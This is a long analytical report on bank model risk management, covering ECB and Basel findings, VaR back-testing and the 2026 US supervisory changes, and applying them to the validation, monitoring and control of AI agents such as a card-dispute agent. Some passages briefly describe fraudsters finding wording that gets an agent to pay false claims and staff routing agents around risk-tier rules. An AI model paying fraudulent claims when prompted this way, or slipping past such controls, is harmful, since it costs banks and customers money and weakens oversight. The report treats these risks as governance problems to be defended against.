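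The bank is considering whether to move its dispute agent to the vendor's next model or raise the credit limit from $500 to $5,000. The new model would replace the most complicated part of the agent, while the higher limit would change one number in the payment software.

The vendor update is a change to the model. The bank can compare the versions on thousands of stored claims, start the new one on 5% of the work, and return to the old one as long as the vendor still offers it. The most the bank can lose on one claim is still $500. It's reasonable to let the new version run before validators finish their work, once it has passed the automatic tests and a round of attacks by skilled testers. Following the ECB's example, the bank would hold back the benefits until the validators finish. It would keep the old limits and rechecks even if the new model looked much better, and it would still use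 approved templates for messages about customers' legal rights. Moving to another vendor's model is closer to building a new agent, so the bank should validate it before use.

The higher limit is a new use. Employees have handled every claim above $500, so the bank has no record of how the agent decides them, and the stored tests include none. The agent would therefore pass every test without being tested on the new claims. Larger claims may also differ in kind, with more of them involving travel bookings or furniture that never arrived, and they attract more capable fraudsters.

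Suppose the agent now pays 250 credits averaging $160, or $40,000 a day in total, and the higher limit would add 60 credits averaging $1,800, or $108,000 a day. The extension would be 270% of the existing amount, while the EBA's draft would require approval for a credit model at 15%. In the earlier example, in which 5,000 customers' assistants each filed two false claims overnight, the possible loss would rise from $5 million to $50 million. Average payments would reach $148,000 a day, just under the $150,000 daily cap the bank was considering, so the agent would hit the cap on many ordinary days and the cards department would soon ask for a higher one.

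The higher limit therefore needs approval before it takes effect, while the vendor update can go ahead with restrictions. A bank that classified changes by how much of the software they altered would reverse these requirements.

While it waits, the bank can gather evidence for raising the limit by having the agent propose credits above $500 and an employee approve or reject each one. Reviewing 60 claims a day at five minutes each would take five hours. After ten weeks, or 50 working days, the bank would have 3,000 of the agent's proposals on large claims to compare with its employees' decisions. It might then raise the limit to $1,000 first, since the agent's record on $700 claims would be better evidence for that step than for a limit of $5,000.

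## How well the practices have worked in banks

The losses at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank show how a model and its checks can fail. To find out how often they do, supervisors and economists have compared many banks. Most studied the models that banks use to calculate their own capital requirements, because banks report their models' estimates to supervisors and researchers can later compare them with actual defaults or trading losses. These models are among the most closely checked in banking, since they normally need a supervisor's approval as well as the bank's own validation.

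### The ECB's inspections of 65 banks

The largest of these reviews began in 2016. According to the ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021), inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large euro-area banks. They reported more than 5,800 faults, called findings, and rated about 30% of them as highly severe. Severe findings were common in every type of model:

| What the inspectors examined | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
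|---|---|
| Chance of default, for households and small firms | 67% |
| Share of a loan lost after default, for the same borrowers | 95% |
| Both estimates, for large companies and banks | 96% |
| Value-at-risk (VaR) method | About 60% |
| Validation and governance of models for losses when a trading partner fails | 60% |

Some of the faults were simple. Banks are supposed to estimate the long-run default rate by averaging the rates for each year. In the ECB's hypothetical example, a growing bank has 25 defaults among 500 borrowers in the first year (5.0%) and 55 among 2,400 in the seventh (2.3%). The average of the seven yearly rates is 3.1%. In several investigations, the bank had instead divided all its defaults by all its borrowers, which in this example gives:

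280 / 10,300 = 2.7%

This method gives more weight to the later years, when the bank had more borrowers and a smaller share of them defaulted. It lowers the estimate by more than a tenth. Anyone who consulted the rule and repeated the calculation could have caught the error.

The inspectors also found weaknesses in validation. In a separate review of 55 banks' governance, based mostly on questionnaires and short visits, validation accounted for 14 of the 45 formal findings, more than any other topic. Banks often lacked suitable back-tests, or numerical limits for when a result was bad enough to act on. Some had no formal process for classifying model changes consistently, and few had a comprehensive framework for model risk.

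The ECB estimated that its corrections, together with the model changes it approved during the review, would raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. At the 8% minimum, banks would need about €22 billion more capital. The 12% isn't an estimate of the models' average error, because the ECB restricted models that set capital requirements too low and had no reason to correct those that set them too high. It also looked mainly at topics where it expected problems, and it acknowledged that some findings came from unclear rules or differences in how countries had interpreted them.

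The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, subject to these corrections. That seems fair given the numbers, but the banks' own checks had missed, or left unfixed, thousands of faults that outsiders then found.

Before the inspections, some banks improved their models, withdrew applications for new ones that they realised would fail, or asked to return to simpler methods. So the prospect of an outside review led to changes that the banks' own validators apparently hadn't secured.

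### Different estimates for the same borrowers

A supervisor can also test models by giving many banks the same task. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), 32 major banks estimated the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. They largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was.

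The differences were large enough to affect how safe a bank appeared. The committee calculated what each bank's capital ratio would be if a typical bank's were 10%. According to American Banker's *Investors must look beyond banks' capital ratios*, 22 of the 32 banks were within one percentage point of that benchmark. In the extreme cases, two banks with the same loans and capital could report ratios of 8% and 12%.

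The Basel Committee ran a similar exercise on trading models with 17 banks in nine jurisdictions. Its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports that for the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was 24% to 30% of the average. If the average had been $100 million, many banks' requirements would have been at least $25 million higher or lower. Three technical choices, such as how many years of data to use, explained about a third of the variation in VaR.

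Banks disagreed even more about how far gains in one position would offset losses in another. For the broadest portfolio, this offsetting reduced VaR by between 60% and 87%, depending on the bank. If the VaRs of the separate positions added up to $100 million, the portfolio's VaR would be $40 million at the bank with the smallest reduction and $13 million at the bank with the largest.

These exercises measure how much the banks disagree, but not how accurate they are. Thirty-two banks could agree closely and all be wrong, and the borrowers in the first exercise default so rarely that there is little data to show which banks are right. The second exercise used hypothetical portfolios, so its results show how much capital requirements could vary rather than how much they actually do. The committee also considers some variety desirable, because the financial system could be less stable if all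 banks used the same model.

The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) compared estimates with outcomes for 35 banks' loans to households and small firms. Estimated default rates were reasonably close to actual ones when averaged across the banks, but the gaps at individual banks were much wider, partly because of local conditions. The report also found that some estimates of how much borrowers would owe at default had no empirical support, and that banks had based some on data from unrelated types of loan.

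### Lower estimates where they save capital

If banks' risk estimates differ only because risk is hard to measure, banks should overestimate it about as often as they underestimate it. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested whether banks underestimate risk when they benefit from doing so.

The study used German loan records from after 2007, when large banks began to calculate capital requirements from their own default estimates. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose estimates determined its capital requirements and others whose estimates didn't. A company could also have one kind of loan from one bank and the other kind from another. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same.

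For the same company in the same year, banks' risk estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements. For a typical borrower, the lower estimates reduced the requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Models that supervisors had approved were more biased than those still awaiting approval.

If the banks had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates, their required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion higher, an increase of 76%. Some of that shortfall may reflect bad luck rather than bias. The comparison between two banks' estimates for the same company is better evidence of the incentive, because bad luck would affect both.

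Three other results make an innocent explanation less likely. The banks charged higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. Underestimation was also worse at banks that were short of capital and under the version of the rules that left more of the estimates to the bank.

Even so, the banks don't seem to have lowered the estimates on their existing loans. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its default estimate didn't change significantly. The estimates were further off for loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for it. Estimates can become less accurate without anyone falsifying them if a bank makes more of the loans whose risk its model underestimates.

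Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States, where banks with less capital gave lower estimates of the same borrower's chance of default. The study used estimates that US agencies collect from banks on large loans shared by several of them, and covered 14,870 such loans and 15 banks between 2010 and 2013. Estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, which could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

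To check whether banks with little capital were just less cautious by nature, Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time. The link between capital and estimates remained. The data are limited, because on average only 2.4 of the 15 banks reported on each loan, and some banks were still in a trial period in which their estimates didn't yet determine capital. The main result also appears in the later journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018).

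More recent work with confidential Federal Reserve data suggests that such disagreement persists and that lenders take it into account. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues found in *Banking on Disagreement* that interest rates were higher on loans where differences in banks' credit models, incentives or access to private information led them to disagree more about the borrower.

### Value-at-risk in calm years and in the crisis

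The evidence on trading models is more favourable, at least for normal times. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, made what they said was the first detailed comparison of large US banks' daily VaR figures with their trading results. Simone Manganelli, an ECB economist who discussed the paper at a conference, gave its answer as "very inaccurate!", but the errors were mostly on the safe side. According to Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, the estimates were too conservative, and the days on which losses exceeded them tended to cluster.

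Some of this caution may not be real, because the trading results included fee income. Manganelli suggested that banks are also cautious because supervisors penalise them when losses exceed VaR too often, but not when VaR is too high.

O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, studied large US banks before, during and after the 2008 financial crisis. The banks' value-at-risk (VaR) estimates were too high before and after the crisis, but during the crisis, losses exceeded VaR far too often and in clusters. They also built simple statistical models from the banks' trading revenues alone. In an earlier version of the study, *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), they reported that all of these simple models were more accurate than the banks' own before the crisis. During the crisis, the best were those that raised their estimates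 quickly after large market movements.

In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) looked for a link between VaR and capital in 497 quarterly reports from large US, European and Canadian banks. A correct 99% VaR should produce about 0.63 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days.

| Period | Exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| Expected from a correct model | 0.63 |
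| 2002–2006 | 0.09 |
| 2007–2009 | 1.52 |
| 2010–2013 | 0.15 |
| Whole period | 0.54 |

The models overstated risk for nine years and understated it in the three years when banks most needed an accurate measure. These errors offset each other, so the models look almost perfect over the whole period. A validator in 2006 would have seen five years of excellent results and no sign that the models would soon understate risk.

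The crisis was a surprise, so a rise in exceptions doesn't prove that banks were hiding risk. Begley and colleagues therefore compared banks within the same quarter. When a bank's equity capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Banks just outside the green zone (up to four exceptions in a year) also had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just inside it. Model quality is unlikely to change sharply between four exceptions and five, but a bank that has left the green zone already faces much of the extra scrutiny and cost, so it has less to lose from further exceptions.

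Banks' VaR estimates were cautious in normal times, whereas the loan models in Germany underestimated defaults every year, including during the recovery. One likely reason for the difference is that errors in VaR show up sooner. Banks can compare a VaR figure with the actual result the next day, and too many exceptions raise their capital requirement by a set amount. Loan defaults take months or years to appear, and Plosser and Santos point out that US rules set no specific penalty for a poor default model. The studies cover different banks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

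### How a biased model can pass validation

A bias of 25% sounds like something a validator should notice, but for a single bank it can be almost invisible. Suppose a bank has 2,000 company loans with a true default rate of 0.40%, and its model says 0.30%. The model predicts six defaults a year, and the bank should expect eight. If the model were correct and the defaults independent, the chance of eight or more in a year would be about:

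1 − P(7 or fewer, when the average is 6) ≈ 26%

No validator would reject a model for a result that a correct one produces every fourth year. To make the gap twice as large as the usual random variation, the bank would need n loans, where:

0.001 × n = 2 × √(0.003 × n), so n = 12,000

With 2,000 loans, that would take six years of records, and longer in practice because defaults cluster in time. Behn and colleagues could detect the bias because they had loans from many banks and a second estimate for the same company.

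Each modelling choice may have been defensible, and each back-test good enough, even though the choices together tended to result in less capital. Validators who review one model at a time can't easily notice this pattern, so these studies don't show that validators were careless.

### Testing the guidance itself

None of these studies tests SR 11-7. The ECB and German evidence comes from banks under European rules. The US studies examine whether incentives affect estimates, not whether guidance improves them. All the models studied had been through some form of checking, so the studies can show that bias remained afterward, but not how much worse the models would have been without it.

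Successful validation also leaves little public evidence. If a validator finds a wrong formula before launch and the developer corrects it, customers and investors never hear about it, but a failure such as JPMorgan's can produce a Senate report. Anyone who judges validation by published cases will therefore underrate it.

Bisetti (2023) measured an effect of bank supervision more generally. After a policy change reduced Federal Reserve supervision of some banks, the ratio of their equity's market value to its book value fell by 7% compared with similar banks. This suggests that supervision benefits investors. But Bisetti found that changes in the banks' risk didn't explain the effect, so the study provides little evidence about model risk management.

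The FDIC did not adopt SR 11-7 until 2017, and then mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets. A researcher could compare model errors at FDIC-supervised banks above and below that size, before and after 2017, which would come closer to a controlled test. The comparison would be difficult because banks of that size have few complex models, some had probably followed the guidance already, and examiners' findings are confidential.

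### Cost and paperwork

Banks have complained that the guidance cost too much for what it achieved. The OCC attributed the 2026 revision to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling technology. Its announcement included no estimate of what the old guidance had cost banks or what losses it had prevented.

The validation workload is large. Behn and colleagues note that many banks have more than 100 models for credit risk alone. At eight weeks each, fully validating 100 models every year would take 800 weeks of work, enough to occupy about 18 full-time validators.

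Some of the old requirements concerned approvals and records more than testing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that SR 11-7 called for a bank's board or its delegates to approve the model risk policies and review them every year. The firm expects the new text to reduce the compliance burden. According to Patomak, the agencies also removed the term "model owner" and much of the detail on developing, validating and monitoring models.

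The European evidence gives the complaint some support. The ECB believes that modelling choices explain more of the differences in banks' risk-weighted assets than governance requirements do, although it says it can't demonstrate this. Repeating the calculation would have corrected a default rate calculated the wrong way, but a board's annual approval of a policy would not.

But the same evidence is a poor argument for less testing. The ECB's inspectors found missing back-tests and uncorrected formulas, and simple models from outside the banks outperformed the banks' own value-at-risk (VaR) models. A bank that wants to save money could reasonably cut the number of required sign-offs first. It should be slower to drop contingency plans for vendor models. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the new guidance no longer explicitly requires these plans, but the requirement was one of the more useful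 provisions for an agent that runs on a vendor's base model.

### Which findings apply to AI agents

Much of the pressure on capital models comes from the capital rules and has no direct equivalent for agents. A bank that lowers the risk rating of its dispute agent doesn't reduce its required capital. If the agent then pays false claims, the bank bears most of the loss, whereas deposit insurance and government support can shift part of the cost of a bank failure to others. There is also no reason to expect the same numbers for agents, such as owners understating risk by 25%.

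The bias itself probably carries over, because it only requires someone who gains from a low figure and has some choice in producing it. The dispute agent's owner meets both conditions, and customers or another department may bear the losses. A risk tier is also more like a loan default estimate than like VaR, because a serious incident may not happen for years and the agent's owner usually faces no consequences if the tier proves too low. The agent's error rate is closer to VaR, since employees can recheck its payments within days. The bank should therefore trust the measured error rate more than the tier.

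The Basel exercises suggest a simple way to test the scoring. The bank could give ten departments the same five invented agents to score. If the departments agree on the order but the cards department scores every agent half a point lower than the others do, a fixed cut-off such as 3.5 doesn't mean the same thing in each department. The bank could then have outsiders score each department's real agents from the same documents the department used. If a department's scores are no lower than other departments' on the invented agents but much lower than the outsiders' on its own agents, it probably isn't reading the scale differently.

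Interest rates showed that the German banks' estimates were off, and a department's other decisions may likewise show how it really views a risk. For example, the cards department might score the dispute agent's consequence as 3, which means a possible loss of up to $1 million, but ask for $3 million of insurance against a single incident. The insurance request probably reflects the department's view more accurately than the score does.

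Goodhart's law is a reason to watch new agents in particular. Once staff know that an agent with a tool that can change records can't be in the low tier, they may build agents that avoid the listed tools and do much the same through email. The bank can compare incident rates for low-tier agents built before and after it published its scoring method. If the newer ones have twice the incident rate, the method no longer measures risk as intended, even if every owner filled in the form truthfully.

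The VaR results also affect how the bank should use the three zones for rechecked claims. Once an agent has made five errors, its owner has already been told about them and faces extra rechecks, and may have little reason to prevent a sixth. Each further error in the amber zone should therefore have its own consequence, such as cutting the agent's credit limit by another $50.

A good average over a long period can also hide a bad month. The dispute agent could get 0.2% of claims wrong for eleven months and 9.8% in December, after fraudsters find a wording that gets false claims paid, and still average 1% for the year. The bank should therefore look at the worst month as well as the average. It should also compare the agent with a simple alternative, as O'Brien and Szerszeń did. A few fixed rules, such as paying any first claim under $100 and referring the rest, would cost almost nothing to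 run on the same claims. If a smaller share of the rules' payments are wrong, the bank has a reason to restrict the agent that doesn't depend on its owner's opinion.

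## What makes the practices bind

Filling in an inventory honestly is a nuisance, but bank departments still list their tools, partly because outsiders can discover and penalize omissions.

Examiners can do this because the law gives them access to a bank's records. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) traces that access to "visitorial powers", a legal term for a government's right to inspect a corporation's affairs. In 1951, the OCC's instructions to examiners already described the section for formal findings, "matters requiring attention", as one of the most important in an examination report.

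Auditors and validators press bank staff to follow the practices, but they are employees too, and a senior manager can pressure them. In 2012, JPMorgan's model reviewers could have rejected the new value-at-risk model but approved it in a hurry. A validator is in a stronger position if an examiner may later read her file. She can then ask the manager to sign a written exception, which many managers are reluctant to do.

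### One weak validation, from discovery to repair

Suppose a national bank has $10 billion of equity and $50 billion of deposits. It uses a model to estimate how much value it would lose if interest rates rose, and it assumes that its deposits have a duration of three years. That figure came from a consultant's study, and the validators accepted it.

An examiner asks for the inventory, picks out the high-tier models and reads their validation reports. In this one she finds no comparison with the bank's own withdrawals. She requests the data, which suggest a duration closer to one year. If rates rose by two percentage points, the difference would be about:

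$50 billion × 2 years × 0.02 = $2 billion

That is a fifth of the bank's equity, so she can argue that the weak validation meets the current standard for a matter requiring attention, because it departs from prudent practice and could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. She probably couldn't argue this if the report had only lacked a signature.

The examiner's letter goes to the board and management. Under the OCC manual, examiners must avoid phrases such as "we recommend", which make a required fix sound optional, but they mustn't prescribe the fix in detail. If managers haven't agreed on a plan by the end of the examination, they have 30 days from receiving the letter to commit to one and name the people responsible.

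The validators then test the assumption against ten years of withdrawals, and the modellers shorten the duration. The corrected model shows a breach of the bank's risk limit, so managers reduce the bank's exposure to rising rates. To deal with the cause, the bank also requires validators to test any consultant's assumption before accepting it.

Examiners normally check progress at least once a quarter. If the bank's internal auditors have a satisfactory rating and have tested the repair, the examiners must rely substantially on that work. They can't keep the matter open to see whether the repair lasts, though they can issue a repeat finding if the same weakness returns.

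If the bank misses its deadline, the OCC can escalate, usually through the steps described in its *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026). The first step is a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that the agency normally doesn't publish. The next is a cease-and-desist order, which is generally public and which a federal court can enforce. Violating an order can lead to fines, and a wilful violation is grounds for receivership, in which the authorities take over the bank. Few banks get near that point, but the possibility helps explain why managers answer the first letter.

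### The same weakness in the dispute agent

Suppose the examiner finds that the bank validated its card-dispute agent only on claims the developers had written. In the earlier example, false claims filed overnight could cost $5 million, which is 0.05% of this bank's equity, so she would struggle to call the harm material. The OCC and FDIC use a lower threshold for larger and riskier banks, and they may look at a single business line, but not at a narrow product that is immaterial to the bank as a whole.

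Examiners can also issue a matter requiring attention for an actual violation of banking law, which gives them another way to address harm to customers. The two agencies include the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers disputed debit-card payments, among these laws. But they don't issue these findings for violations of federal consumer financial law at banks with more than $10 billion of assets, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is the main supervisor. At a smaller bank, they could act on a pattern of mishandled claims, but only after the violations had happened.

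The third route is security. The OCC and FDIC accept that some technology weaknesses are severe enough to threaten a bank's finances, and give unsupported operating systems as an example. An agent that strangers could use to reach records across the bank might be that serious a weakness, but one that sometimes pays a false $500 claim wouldn't.

The examiner may therefore be limited to a supervisory observation. She can't demand an action plan or track the bank's response, and she can't turn the observation into a formal finding just because the bank ignored it. The observation still has some force because she can use the facts behind it to support the bank's rating. In May, the agencies' joint council proposed to tie ratings more closely to material financial condition, which would probably weaken that force.

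### What changed in 2026

Two changes together produced this result. In April, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies issued SR 26-2, which ruled out criticism for non-compliance alone but still allowed action for violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices. In August, the OCC and FDIC narrowed "unsafe or unsound" to imprudent conduct that has materially harmed a bank's finances, or is likely to materially harm them or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. The joint rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), but the OCC's manuals had included the new standards since 27 August.

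Under the rule, failing to fix a matter requiring attention is not in itself an unsafe or unsound practice. The bank must still fix it, but if it doesn't, the agency needs separate grounds for a cease-and-desist order.

Nearly 200 banks may also move from a 12-month to an 18-month cycle of on-site examinations, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*. An agent that changes every two weeks would go through about 39 versions between examinations, up from 26.

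### The case for and against softer supervision

Supporters of the change argue that examiners had been spending too much of banks' time on paperwork. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, said in the agency's August announcement that examiners and banks should prioritize material financial risks and substantive violations over policies, process and documentation (OCC, 2026). The FDIC describes its own reforms in similar terms. One commenter on the rule told the agencies that a high percentage of findings concerned non-financial risks.

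The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, mostly because they will have fewer findings to deal with. That is about $100,000 for each of the 986 institutions it supervises. The agency acknowledged that examiners might identify some risks later, which could lead to larger losses and, in extreme cases, bank failures. It considered this unlikely but did not quantify it. The American Action Forum, a think tank that views the rule favourably, warns that the shift may remain largely theoretical unless supervisors also change their habits.

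Opponents say examiners will now act too late. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and four other senators asked the agencies in a February letter to withdraw the proposal (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They argued that regulators would have to ignore unlikely but catastrophic risks until the harm was evident, according to American Banker's *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*. The agencies replied that a matter requiring attention needs only a reasonable expectation of harm, a lower standard than "likely", and that "reasonably foreseeable" can include outcomes that aren't the most probable.

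Both sides cite the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has said that supervisors failed to identify, understand and act on the material risks that contributed to it. Senators quoted her in a July letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) and agreed that supervision had to be stronger. The OCC and FDIC argue that the new standard would have let supervisors issue a finding in 2022, because a large rise in interest rates was foreseeable.

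The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review. That supports Gould's complaint, since a board with 31 findings may not see which problem could destroy the bank. It also suggests that the examiners' main failing was that they didn't make the bank fix the problems they had found, and the new rule makes it harder for examiners to force such fixes.

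The softer approach is easier to defend for a bank's interest-rate model than for its agents. An examiner can show how a bad assumption about deposits could threaten the whole bank. But the harm from an agent may fall mostly on customers, or be small until the bank has hundreds of agents running on the same base model. Inventories and validation are also mostly process and documentation, so examiners will now often have to wait for the damage these practices are supposed to prevent.

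*Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes the result as a shift of responsibility to the banks. That may work at banks whose managers already listen to their validators, but validators at other banks have lost some of their outside support.

In October, Warren asked regulators to scrap the new limits because they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general had warned Congress about AI and the financial system in September, as Pape reported. The attorneys general can't simply do the examiners' job themselves, because under the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Cuomo v. Clearing House*, they can sue a national bank to enforce some state laws but have no general right to inspect its books.

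### What examiners are asking about AI

The formal powers have shrunk, but examiners are asking banks more about advanced AI. According to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. In Europe, the Bank of England and the ECB are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. This account relies on unnamed sources, so it's hard to tell how many banks have faced these questions or what happens if a bank answers poorly.

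A bank needs good records to answer examiners' questions. It can say whether any agent runs on a Chinese-developed model only if every deployment, including agents that came with a supplier's software, is linked to a record of its base model. It could show that it can control an agent by producing the date and result of the agent's last shutdown drill. Without an inventory, the bank would have to ask every department, which would take long enough for an examiner to notice.

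But banks can't easily tell what a satisfactory answer is. In a June letter to the Treasury on AI agents, Senator Mark Warner wrote that many banks get AI through vendors and face examiners' scrutiny without clearly defined expectations (Warner, 2026). State regulators have since published questions that their examiners may use, as Pape reported in September. The OCC's examiner framework, issued on 4 November, also gives banks a better idea of the topics examiners may raise, but it sets no supervisory expectations.

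### Organisations without bank examiners

A hospital, a software company or an AI laboratory can copy a bank's inventory form in an afternoon. It can't copy the examiner. Five other sources of pressure might take her place:

| Source of pressure | Who checks | With what access | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses | National authorities | Documents, logs and, if necessary, premises | Orders to correct or stop; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
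| Contract | The customer | Whatever the contract allows | Lost business; damages, often up to a cap |
| Insurance | The insurer | Mostly the applicant's own answers, until there is a claim | A higher price, an exclusion or an unpaid claim |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification firm that the organisation pays | Records and interviews within an agreed scope | Loss of the certificate |
| Voluntary policy | The organisation, or reviewers it invites | Whatever the organisation shares | Mostly embarrassment |

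**The EU AI Act** comes closest to bank supervision. An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor it, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. But an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

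The list includes systems that triage emergency patients, so a European hospital using one will have to comply in December 2027. It includes credit scoring but not payment disputes, so the dispute agent is probably not covered. A software company's coding agent generally isn't covered either, even if it can delete a customer's database. The existing financial supervisor normally enforces the Act for high-risk AI that banks use in financial services, so banks will again deal with inspectors who know them.

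**Contracts** can cover agents that the Act leaves out. A customer can demand an inventory, test results, notice of changes and the right to send its own auditor, though large customers get these terms more easily than small ones. Damages may also fall short of the loss. If a contract limits them to a year's fees of $120,000 and the agent causes a $2 million loss, the customer bears most of it. A supplier to banks may also face federal examination, because the law lets bank supervisors examine some services that outside companies perform for banks.

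**Insurance** gives managers a financial reason to answer questions truthfully. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication (logins that require more than a password), and the two sides soon agreed to cancel it. An insurer could also sue to cancel a policy over a false statement about AI agents. But insurers usually learn the truth after the loss, and they may prefer to exclude AI from the policy, in which case nobody would check the answers about agents.

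**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. Auditors from a certification firm check whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and followed its own procedures. They normally return every year and repeat the full audit every three years. Certification is useful evidence that somebody maintains the inventory, but it doesn't validate any agent, and an organisation can choose a scope that leaves out its riskiest department. The certification firm also has a commercial reason not to lose a client.

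Voluntary policies depend on an organisation's willingness to enforce them against itself. AI laboratories have the expertise to test their agents thoroughly, and outside reviewers can help, as SecureBio did when its findings led OpenAI to change a model before release. But SecureBio had access only because OpenAI granted it, whereas a bank can't refuse an examination by its supervisors. California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its published safety framework. That law is mainly about catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't help much with an agent that issues wrong refunds to a laboratory's customers.

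US hospitals, unlike software companies, have an outside inspector. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, sends surveyors without notice, and losing accreditation can threaten a hospital's Medicare payments. The commission's 2025 guidance on AI is voluntary. If it made an agent inventory a condition of accreditation, hospitals would face something much closer to a bank examination than any certificate offers.

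An organisation can also give its validators real power without waiting for a regulator. It can set up its systems to block an agent from patient records or payments until a validator has approved that version, and allow only the board's audit committee to overrule the validator. A manager in a hurry then can't ignore a validator's refusal. The board can still remove the control, so it works best alongside a contract that requires the organisation to tell its customers if the control is removed.

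### The supply and cost of validators

All these arrangements need people who can judge an agent. A validator for a hospital's triage agent has to know how to test a language model, how to attack one and how to recognize a good triage decision. Few people have all three skills, and those who do could often earn more building agents. Nobody seems to publish a count of qualified validators.

The OCC's cost analysis gives some idea of the price. It lists consultants' rates of $300 to $1,200 an hour at top firms and $150 to $300 at others. At 40 hours a week, an eight-week validation takes 320 hours:

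| Type of firm | Hourly rate | Eight-week validation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-tier | $150–$300 | $48,000–$96,000 |
| Top-tier | $300–$1,200 | $96,000–$384,000 |

The rates are for consultants who help banks respond to findings, and they come partly from a 2019 article on accounting firms, so an agent specialist may well cost more today. Even the lowest figure is too much to spend on reviewing an agent that saves a small clinic $20,000 a year. The clinic would do better to reduce the agent's permissions until a cheaper review is enough.

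Examiners are in short supply too. In a June letter to the Treasury, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Warren complained that the examiner workforce was being cut while AI-enabled cyber threats were growing. An examiner who can't tell a good agent test from a bad one will tend to check only whether the report exists, the kind of supervision Gould wants to end.

Organisations that use the same product can share some of the work of validating it. If ten hospitals buy the same triage agent and each spends eight weeks validating it, the total is 80 weeks of work. If they instead pay for one six-week test of the common parts, and each spends two weeks testing the agent with its own patients, tools and permissions, the total falls to 26 weeks. The hospitals should choose and pay the shared validators themselves, because a vendor that pays for the test can look for a more lenient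 tester next year. Each hospital still needs someone with the authority to reject the agent if the local results are bad.
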